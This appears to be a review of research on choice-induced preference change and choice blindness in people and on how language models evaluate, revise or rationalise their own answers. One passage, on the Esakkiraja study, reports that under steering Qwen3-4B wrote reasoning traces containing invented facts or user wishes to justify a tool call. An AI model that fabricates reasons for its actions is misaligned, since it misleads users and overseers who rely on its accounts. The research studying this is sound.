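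Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) used this kind of control in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*. Participants rated foods, chose between pairs of them and rated them again during fMRI brain scans. Difficult choices still changed the ratings, mainly by lowering those of rejected foods, and the change was larger than the control condition could explain. Activity in the striatum, a region that responds to how rewarding something is, also changed, which makes it less likely that participants had only adjusted their ratings to look consistent.

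Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) avoided the artefact in a different way in *Do decisions shape preference?* They told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names appeared too briefly to read. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols, and the experimenters decided which destination each person had "chosen", so the choice could not reveal an existing preference. Participants still rated the destination more highly afterwards, but not when a computer made the choice for them.

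Two later papers give evidence that the effect is real. In *Cognitive dissonance resolution is related to episodic memory*, Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) repeated the study by Izuma and colleagues with an additional control and found that preference change was closely tied to whether people remembered their choices. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the artefact and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Experiments from before 2010 that did not control for the artefact overstate the effect by an unknown amount.

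The artefact can appear whenever someone compares ratings before and after a choice, because ratings that move closer to a true preference look like self-justification. A study of a language model's ratings would need the same control.

### Choice blindness

If believing that one made a choice is enough to change memory, people might also defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). Each of the 120 participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each participant did this fifteen times, and on three of those occasions the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

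Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only after the experiment. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some named details that only this face had, such as earrings, which cannot have been the reason for the original choice. Explanations for the swapped faces were about as confident, emotional and specific as those for unmanipulated choices.

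The experiment shows that people can produce a convincing reason for a choice without access to what caused it. It does not follow that their reasons are always invented, because an explanation for a real choice may be accurate even if it sounds no different from an invented one. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little to most people, and they might notice a swap more often if they cared about the outcome. (Researchers have since adapted the procedure for language models, whose earlier answers are easy to replace.)

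Misleading people about what they chose can also affect their later choices. In *Choice blindness and preference change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues gave participants a second chance to choose between the same faces. After an unnoticed swap, people more often picked the face they had originally rejected. Like the result of the blind choice of holidays, this is hard to attribute to an existing preference, because participants had first chosen the other face.

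### When sticking with a choice is reasonable

A person can refuse to change their mind without being biased, because switching may take time, money or effort, as it did for the participants who had to move a handle back across the screen. Suppose there are two options, the right answer earns 10 points, and switching loses 2 points. If $q$ is the probability that the other option is right, switching raises the expected reward by $10q-10(1-q)$, which exceeds the 2-point penalty only when $q$ is above 0.6. Someone who thinks the other option is 55% likely to be right should keep their choice but report only 45% confidence in it. The penalty doesn't affect which option is right, so if they report 60% confidence after staying, they are biased.

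Poor memory can justify higher confidence as well. Someone who has forgotten the original evidence can still treat their choice as evidence, as in the second-order model. If they are right 80% of the time in such cases, the odds are 4 to 1 that the choice was correct. New evidence that favours the other option by 3 to 1 lowers those odds to 4 to 3, or 57% confidence. They should therefore keep their choice, though an observer who sees only the new evidence might call this stubborn.

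The same reasoning goes wrong if the person still remembers the evidence. Say the original evidence gave odds of 4 to 1. The choice came from that evidence, so it adds nothing new, but someone who counts both will get odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence, when it should be 80%.

Qiu, Luu and Stocker (2020) used simulations to explore a related benefit in *Benefits of commitment in hierarchical inference*. An observer first decides on a category, such as whether lines tilt left or right, and then estimates the exact angle as if that decision were certain to be correct. This generally makes estimates worse, but it improves them when the category is fairly clear. The benefit grows when noise in memory corrupts the original impression, so a firm decision can protect against forgetting. Rollwage and colleagues likewise suggest that ignoring contrary evidence could help when new information is distracting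 or misleading, although the new information in their own task was always helpful.

To distinguish reasonable persistence from bias, a researcher therefore has to measure confidence separately from the final choice and know how much of the original evidence the person still has. The available evidence is easier to check in a language model. When the question and any supporting documents are still in its input, the model can draw on them again, so poor memory is little reason for it to favour its earlier answer.

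## How a transformer evaluates an answer it has just given

People judging moving dots receive late evidence about the question, but a transformer does not. Once it has written an answer, however, its computation at every later token can use the whole answer, which did not yet exist when it computed the answer's first token.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives an example that suggests why this might help. A model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there, because the club is a poor cue for the band. Suppose the model answers "Blur". Once that word is in the text, the network can retrieve what it has stored about Blur, which will not include the Boardwalk. If the model had answered "Oasis", the same step would have retrieved the club. The answer acts as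 a second cue, which can help the model retrieve information that the question alone did not.

The network also gets more steps of computation. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so the network cannot apply more layers to the first word of a difficult answer. But layer 25 at a later token can use what the first 24 layers computed for each word of the answer. The result is post-decision evidence only in a loose sense, because it comes from the same parameters that produced the answer. If those parameters encode a false fact, the evaluation may well repeat the mistake. Such shared errors are like the correlated noise in the second-order model.

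### Stored in advance or computed on request

The architecture makes such an evaluation possible, but a trained network need not carry one out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about where a model's verbal confidence comes from. The first is that the network automatically evaluates an answer once it is complete, stores the result at a nearby token, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for confidence. The second is that the network works out its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and answer.

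The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, of which the model answered 77.4% correctly. In a new prompt, the model saw each question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break (the post-answer token), an instruction listing ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which it named a class. A small flaw in the design is that the prompt opens by announcing an answer that the model gave earlier, which may hint, even before the instruction, that a judgment will follow.

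The steering experiment used the difference between the model's average state for the 25 answers with the highest confidence and its average state for the 25 with the lowest, all of them correct. Adding this direction at the post-answer token raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the post-answer token had no effect. If the network computed confidence only on request, steering at the post-answer token should have had no effect either.

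For activation patching, the researchers overwrote the answer with an average of 100 other answers, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the post-answer token in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring its neighbour recovered none. The 24% is modest, but it came from restoring a single state while the damage remained everywhere else. Ablating the post-answer token partly disrupted the confidence reports.

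These results don't rule out that the post-answer token merely holds a copy of the answer, which later tokens then evaluate. The best evidence in Kumaran and colleagues' study that the token holds an evaluation comes from swapping states between questions. When they moved the post-answer state from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two equally confident answers did not produce these shifts. If the state held only the answer, any swap would have paired the question with an unrelated answer, and confidence should have dropped regardless of the confidence of the answer the state came from.

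The researchers argue that their interventions kept the network within its normal range of states, since the altered states pointed in almost the same direction as the originals. This holds for the weaker of the two main steering strengths, but at the stronger one the similarity fell to about 0.992, below the 0.998 or more that is normal between states from different questions. A better argument is that the same steering moved the neighbouring token's state about as far without affecting confidence.

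### The path from answer to report

To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, so that one token's state could no longer draw on the other's. Their short prompt asked for a confidence digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking it from the post-answer token changed about 21%. Blocking the post-answer token from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came several layers earlier.

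| Step in Gemma 3 27B | Layers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information passes from the answer to the post-answer token | 22–28 | Attention blocking |
| The state at the post-answer token influences stated confidence | 21–26 | Steering, patching, swapping |
| Information passes from the post-answer token to the final colon | 30–36 | Attention blocking, short prompt only |
| The state at the final colon determines the report | 30 onwards | Steering, patching |

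The route is less clear-cut in the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the final colon. There, blocking the colon's attention to the post-answer token had no effect, and blocking every later token's attention to it changed only 20% of the reports. Blocking every later token's attention to the last word of the answer changed 50%, but only 20% when the post-answer token could still attend to that word.

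The post-answer token can therefore pass on much of what the network needs from the end of the answer, but other routes exist. The experiments don't rule out that some tokens in the instruction also evaluate the answer after the request has begun. Kumaran and colleagues call stored evaluation the dominant pathway, though not the only one, which seems right for the short prompt but a little strong for the long one.

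### Is it more than answer probability?

A stored evaluation could still be first-order if it only summarised how probable the answer's tokens had been. To test this, the researchers calculated six summaries of the tokens' log probabilities: the average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together the six explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the state at the post-answer token explained a further 38%.

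That figure comes from layer 40, after the layers where information passes to the final colon. It measures what the state contains, and may overstate what the model uses in its report. The six summaries also describe only the tokens the model wrote. They leave out how probable the competing answers were and how the model divided probability among different wordings of the same answer. A first-order signal could include both, so the result rules out a simple readout of answer probability but not every first-order account.

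The last token before the answer provides another test, since its state directly produces the answer's first word. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on stated confidence. A probe could predict about 20% of the variation in confidence from this state, against about 75% from the post-answer token. (These probes used a different setting from the ones in the 38% analysis, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

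*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by an overlapping team, reports that in a multiple-choice task, Gemma 3 27B's state just before answering already predicted 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence. Its state at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost none. The options put the text of the eventual answer in the prompt before the model picks it. The evaluation therefore seems to require that a candidate answer be present, but not that the model has already chosen it.

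The main pattern also appeared with a confidence scale from 0 to 100, with the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, although the swap effect on the exam questions was a trend that did not reach statistical significance. The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the post-answer token also worked in this model, but ablating the token had no effect. Probes could read confidence from tokens throughout the reasoning, increasingly so towards the end, which suggests that the network could use other copies of the confidence information. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there was little variation in its confidence to explain.

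### Catching errors and fixing them

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the same stored evaluation lets a model catch its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each answer in response to a second prompt. A third prompt showed it the first answer and the verdict, and it answered again. The second prompt does not begin by announcing the evaluation, so no request for one comes before the post-answer token.

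The verdicts come from the worked example of 100 answers, in which d′ was 1.67 and the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. About a third of these changed answers became correct.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the model from revising correct ones, accuracy instead rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024)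 argued the opposite.

Part of the disagreement comes from how many answers were wrong to begin with. If 95 of 100 answers are right, a review that corrects two of the five errors but makes three right answers wrong lowers accuracy. Gemma had more errors to fix, and it endorsed 98% of its right answers, so most of them were not revised. The tasks also differed, in that recalling a fact involves no chain of steps to check for mistakes.

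Huang and colleagues also warned that self-correction can appear to help because the first prompt was poor. In one earlier study, self-correction had raised scores on a sentence-writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

The warning may apply to Gemma's 3.7-point gain, because the first prompt forbade reasoning and the second answers often contained some. Reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. Grading adds some uncertainty too, because GPT-4o marked both sets of answers, and its grades agreed with simple string matching on 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the longer second ones.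 A control could measure how much of the gain comes from evaluation by having the model answer again with the same freedom to reason, but without seeing its first answer or its verdict.

### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the layer 30 state at the post-answer token, and these predicted the model's later verdict on its answer with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, the probes separated those the model would reject from those it would endorse with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of answer probability and stated confidence. Predictions from the wording and length of the question and answer reached only 0.564 across all answers. The model's verdict was therefore largely determined before it was prompted to give one.

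A verdict that the model settles early can still be wrong. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Gemma rejected only 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers, so a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, would still miss the other 1,224 errors.

Stated confidence also predicted the model's verdict on its answer far better than answer probability did. The gap was especially large among wrong answers, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and answer probability was no better than guessing (0.48). But answer probability was slightly better at predicting whether the answer was correct (0.76 against 0.74). The evaluation behind the verdict is partly separate from answer probability, but that doesn't make it a better guide to whether the answer is correct.

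The paper's most striking claim is that the post-answer state indicates which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe distinguished successful corrections from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.614, a real but weak signal. The other available signals, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict, did no better than chance.

Kumaran and colleagues point to stronger results in other settings. The probes reached 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma had to correct wrong answers that GPT-4o had made up. However, Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its own, so predicting a successful correction mostly meant predicting whether it already knew the answer. The probes reached 0.862 in a task where the model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neither. Correction is much easier in this task than finding a new name,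 because only two labels remain once the model drops the first. The closest comparison is Qwen 2.5 7B, with 0.679 on its own trivia errors.

A verdict probe trained on the sentence task predicted trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task. Probes for whether a correction would succeed performed close to chance when transferred in either direction. If the state does contain information about which errors the model can fix, the form of that information seems to depend on the task.

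### Sufficient but not necessary

The causal experiments on error detection used 1,000 trivia questions, on which Gemma's d′ was 1.17. Blanking out the content of the answer reduced d′ to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer token's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state of the answer's last token at layer 15, or of the prompt's last token at layer 35, recovered all of it. This order matches the path for confidence, from the answer through the post-answer token to the output.

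However, ablating the information at the post-answer token changed d′ by no more than 0.06 at any layer, so the model could detect errors about as well without it. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 22 eliminated error detection.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, based on a joint ablation. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone left a d′ of 0.82, and ablating the post-answer token as well left 0.31. The post-answer token therefore contributes when the last answer token is damaged, but the network does not depend on it. Because the last answer token represents both the answer and any evaluation of it, it is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers reasonably treat the post-answer token as the clearer place to study the evaluation.

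The same experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, except that blanking out the answer reduced d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of the model's apparent ability to detect errors remained. Its judgments could presumably still reflect how hard the question was, and rejecting answers to hard questions catches errors without checking the answers. This explanation does not work for Gemma, which lost almost all of its apparent ability to detect errors when the answer was blanked out.

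### Recall and recognition

Kumaran and colleagues use a comparison with human memory to explain how a network can detect an error it failed to avoid. People often fail to recall a name but recognise it when they hear it, and they can reject a wrong name even when they can't recall the right one. Kumaran and colleagues liken generating an answer to recall and evaluating a finished answer to recognition.

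Other groups have found a similar gap in models. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The training text only stated the facts. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the correct answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44% after training on a specialist subject, but scores on multiple-choice tests held steady. This comparison is looser because TriviaQA and the multiple-choice tests covered different facts.

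Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Most models had more trouble producing an answer when the question reversed the order in which the source text presented the fact. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the original order and 74% when the order was reversed. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea that a candidate answer gives the network a cue that the question lacks.

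Recognising a correct answer is easier than catching one's own error. A multiple-choice test includes the right answer, whereas a model checking its own wrong answer sees only the wrong one. Models can also accept too many answers as correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models generated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

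In the trivia experiment, Gemma accepted made-up answers more often when they were more plausible. It accepted 2% of wrong answers from an unrelated field, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 31% of plausible wrong answers. On the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. The prompt attributed the made-up answers to "the candidate", which could also have affected the result. A model's own errors are answers that the network favoured during generation, so an evaluation that draws on the same stored knowledge will tend to rate them as plausible too.

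The experiment also shows that the transformer can check an answer against the question even if it did not write the answer. This is compatible with the second-order model, in which judging one's own choice resembles judging a colleague's, but it gives no reason to think the transformer has special access to how it reached its own answer.

### How well the second-order reading holds up

Kumaran and colleagues, who include Nathaniel Daw, conclude that language models implement a second-order architecture of the kind that Fleming and Daw described. They argue that because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, the signal that produced an answer must favour that answer, so any later judgement that the answer is wrong must come from another source.

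The argument has two gaps. First, a first-order system can also rate its best answer as probably wrong when a question has many possible answers. Second, greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose the network gives "Boston" a probability of 0.35, "New York" 0.25 and "New Orleans" 0.20. The first word "New" has a probability of 0.45, so the model writes "New York", although "Boston" was the more probable answer. A later switch to "Boston" would need no new evaluation. Most answers in the experiment were one to three tokens long, so this cannot happen often, but it could account for some of the corrections.

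The data are more convincing than the argument. Answer probability did not predict which of its errors the model rejected, as it should have if the model were simply rejecting improbable answers. Qwen 2.5 7B also changed about half of its wrong answers but only about 2% of its right ones, so the revisions did more than add noise.

As a further control, the researchers had Gemma answer each question 20 more times, with random sampling, and recorded how often it was right. The post-answer state still improved their predictions of whether the model would change its answer and whether the second answer would be right. This control measures how reliably the network can produce the correct answer. But a model can be consistently wrong, so a sharper test of the first-order account would be to count how often the 20 samples repeated the answer the model had given.

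On balance, the evidence suggests that a transformer's evaluation of its answer is partly separate from the probability it gave that answer, and that this evaluation affects both its stated confidence and its verdict on the answer. The evidence does not show that the evaluation is independent enough to catch most errors.

### Evidence from other groups

The interventions at the post-answer token seem so far to come from a single group at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemma. The nearest independent work is *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which traced inflated confidence in 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token of the prompt. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections removed 74% to 79% of the signal. This result agrees with the final stage of the path in Gemma, but the study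 did not test the stored evaluation that comes before it.

Zhao and colleagues found these components using cases in which the model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, and its confidence fell sharply when the researchers substituted the correct answer. In such cases the evaluation is affected by the same mistake that produced the answer, so consulting it again would only entrench the error.

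*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe of Qwen 2.5 3B's internal state could predict whether the model's written-out solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. But steering the model along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and patching in states from correct solutions lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. Asking the model to retry only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point. The researchers describe the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

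These experiments tested whether the signal could repair the model's reasoning. The DeepMind group tested whether it influences the model's confidence and verdicts, which it might do without repairing the reasoning. The small gain from retrying also qualifies Huang and colleagues' explanation for failed self-correction, because the model could rarely produce better solutions even with perfect knowledge of which ones were wrong.

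*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested five models by inserting errors into the text they were reasoning from. Probes detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but the strength of the probe's signal did not predict whether an error would carry through to the final answer.

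## Whether reasoning models revise their answers or justify them

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Traces often contain phrases such as "wait, let me check that again", which read like a person changing their mind. A trace might work like evidence accumulation, with each sentence adding support for one answer or another. Or it might work like the explanations in the choice blindness experiments, where people gave fluent reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know which answer a model favours partway through the trace.

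### Following an answer through a trace

The most direct method is to force an early answer. The researcher cuts off the reasoning trace after a sentence, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the answer. Repeating this after every sentence gives a sequence of answers.

A forced answer is the one a model gives when its reasoning is interrupted, and it may differ from the answer the model would have reached by continuing. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 90 points where it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a sentence announcing an error and naming a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right 32% of the time. When the model was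 allowed to continue reasoning instead, its final answer was right 94% of the time, about as often as without the insertion.

Letting the model finish its trace from an intermediate point does not help under greedy decoding. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out, the software simply reproduces the same text, so the final answer is bound to match. They read the answer's probability instead. For a yes-or-no question, let $S(\text{yes})$ be the log-probability that the model gives at some point to the words stating a "yes" verdict, and $S(\text{no})$ the same for "no". Then

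$$\delta = S(\text{yes}) - S(\text{no})$$

Zhang and colleagues date commitment to the first token at which the eventual answer leads by a margin of at least 2 in δ and then keeps its lead until the answer appears. When "yes" leads by 2, it has 88% of the probability the two answers share. On short tasks such as judging whether a sum is even, with the verdict on the last line, Qwen3-4B-Instruct committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. It also committed early to some wrong answers, so early commitment does not show that an answer is correct. The measure depends on how the researcher words the two answers, and steering that shifted δ did not reliably change what the model wrote.

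Probes can read an answer from the internal state without interrupting the model, but they may pick up the candidate the model is about to name rather than its final answer. A trace that compares several candidates names them one after another, and the state just before each name has to contain what the network needs to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the state just before the trace first named a wrong candidate. One predicted that candidate and the other predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic puzzles, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

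The result reversed in Qwen3-8B on exam questions, where a probe with access to the whole trace so far decoded the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe all differed, so it is unclear which of them caused the reversal. A successful answer probe therefore needs the next-candidate comparison as a control before anyone treats it as evidence of a decision.

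### Traces in which the answer settles early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several open models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Across all questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results differed widely between tasks. In the table, smoothing means counting a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences.

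| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Average number of switches | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

"Decide early" is a fair description of choosing a tool, but not of mathematics, where about 80% of answers changed at least once.

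Text that comes after an answer stops changing may still affect the result. For example, when random noise is added up over a fixed time, the running total changes sign for the last time before the halfway point in half of all runs, even though later steps count as much as earlier ones. To show that the rest of a reasoning trace has no effect, researchers have to alter it or show that the answer's probability has stopped changing.

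Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied reasoning traces from three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They tracked each model's confidence in the answer it gave when forced to answer partway through the trace. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence mostly stayed near its starting level and then jumped to near its final level. The largest one-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call this jump the commitment boundary. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B, depending on the task, and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but confidence stayed high.

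A running total of many small pieces of evidence would not usually change like this, but a calculation might, because its answer becomes available when the calculation is finished.

Scalena and colleagues tested the two parts of the trace by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard competition problems. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but only 61% of the time when they altered 20% before it. The two conditions are not fully comparable, because in the second the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have corrected the altered numbers. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of answers changed, so the later text can still affect the answer even though it adds little in a normal run.

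The models also made real revisions before the boundary. Many traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses, and those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning raised confidence substantially. Their results therefore exclude the cases that account for most of the 32% figure, in which the model gives the same answer with or without reasoning.

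Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that reasoning models justify answers they have already chosen, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies directly. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted this choice before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both sets of tasks. The early prediction agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. But whether a request needs a tool depends largely on the request and the tools available, so the probe may have detected how well the two matched rather than a decision by the model.

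Steering gives better evidence. At the highest strength, steering with the direction that separated the two choices reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the task and whether the direction was added or subtracted. An unrelated direction of similar size reversed none. The traces usually supported the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not. Under steering, its trace included the argument that the user might want the volume set, and it set the volume to 100. On one set of tasks, two other language models classified the traces in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. Of the 58 traces they classified the same way, 53 contained invented facts or wishes that supported the call.

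This looks much like choice blindness, except that in those experiments the explanations could not have caused the choice, because the experimenters swapped the photographs after people had chosen. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their steering direction from the model's state before the trace, but kept adding it while the model wrote. The invented facts may therefore have been steps towards the altered choice rather than a defence of a choice already made. Steering only before the first word of the trace would distinguish these two possibilities.

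### Preferences that keep switching

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much less stability. In the study, gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before every move, the model saw the whole grid, wrote a trace and chose one of four directions. The researchers forced the model to choose at about 98,000 points within 1,276 decisions.

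The model's preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter, and switches became steadily rarer. This gradual change resembles evidence accumulation more than the single jump that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model does. However, the two studies used different tasks and counted switches differently. Okcu and colleagues counted every change in the leading move, however slight, whereas Scalena and colleagues ignored low-confidence guesses. In Datta and colleagues' mathematics traces, smoothing alone cut the number of switches from 7.15 to 1.64.

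The preferred move typically settled 49% of the way through the trace. That alone is little evidence of early commitment, because a running total of pure noise also settles about halfway. A better sign is that the preference nearly always settled before the choice appeared in the text, typically 523 tokens earlier.

Few of the switches seem to have happened because the model noticed a mistake about the grid. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about its current situation, and only 14 of the 682 switches came with a change in whether any of the answers was correct. In 161 switches the model went from preferring a best move to preferring a worse one, and in 66 of these it still described its situation correctly. The reversals look more like those in Atiya and colleagues' mouse-tracking task, where people changed course without receiving new evidence.

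A model can also have the right answer early and then lose it for a while. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on long additions, forcing them to answer at different points in the reasoning. The model could often give the right sum before it had written anything, but accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. Whichever stage wrote or continued the trace, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a right answer by the halfway point that stayed right at every later point tested, and at most 44.4% had done so by 80% of the way through.

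Some of this dip must come from the interruption, because a model stopped partway through a column of digits may offer a partial result. Dalton's warning, which dates from November 2026 like that of Han and colleagues, still seems right. An answer that a probe can read early may not be the one the model currently prefers, may not last through the next few steps, and may play no part in producing the output. Researchers need to show that the answer persists before they call it a commitment.

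### Whether reversals in mid-trace help

If "wait" meant that a model had detected an error, traces with a visible change of course should do better than similar traces without one. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics or the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and had GPT-4o flag traces in which the model abandoned one strategy for another.

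| Model and task | Traces with a change of course | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In the paper's headline comparison for the smallest model, traces with a change of course were 2.57% accurate and traces without one were 16.44% accurate. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a change come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The mathematics results are more informative, but models presumably change course more often on hard problems, which would lower the accuracy of those traces. Comparing traces of the same problem and adjusting for sampling temperature shrank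 the gap for the 1.5B model from 18 percentage points to 8. The advantage on crosswords also shrank and was no longer statistically reliable.

An 8-point deficit still does not show that reversals do harm. Even on the same problem, a trace that is already going wrong gives more reason to change course. A fair test would branch from the same point in a trace, with a reversal in one branch and none in the other. The models were also weak by current standards: training raised the 1.5B model from 31% to 35% in mathematics. The data do make it unlikely that spontaneous reversals were a major source of right answers in these models. (Adding "wait" from outside is a different intervention, with different effects.)

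Other traces do reverse an early answer. "Some" literally means "at least some" but often suggests "some but not all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that Nemotron-Nano-9B endorsed the "some but not all" reading in 64.1% of items after 128 tokens of reasoning but in only 11.5% at the end. For EXAONE-Deep, the rate fell from 61.5% to 17.9%. In most of the models tested, the final rate was also far below the rate without reasoning, so the reasoning did more than justify an initial answer. Everyday speakers use both readings, though, so the models changed their interpretation but did not clearly correct an error.

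Ward and colleagues (2025) and Venhoff and colleagues (2025) reported that backtracking reuses directions already present in the internal states of base models, which have not yet been trained as reasoning models. Dalton summarises the work by Venhoff and colleagues as showing that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use such mechanisms more productively. Dalton's results on addition problems partly fit this view. Probes could decode the digits to carry about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but traces written after it led models from every training stage to more accurate sums.

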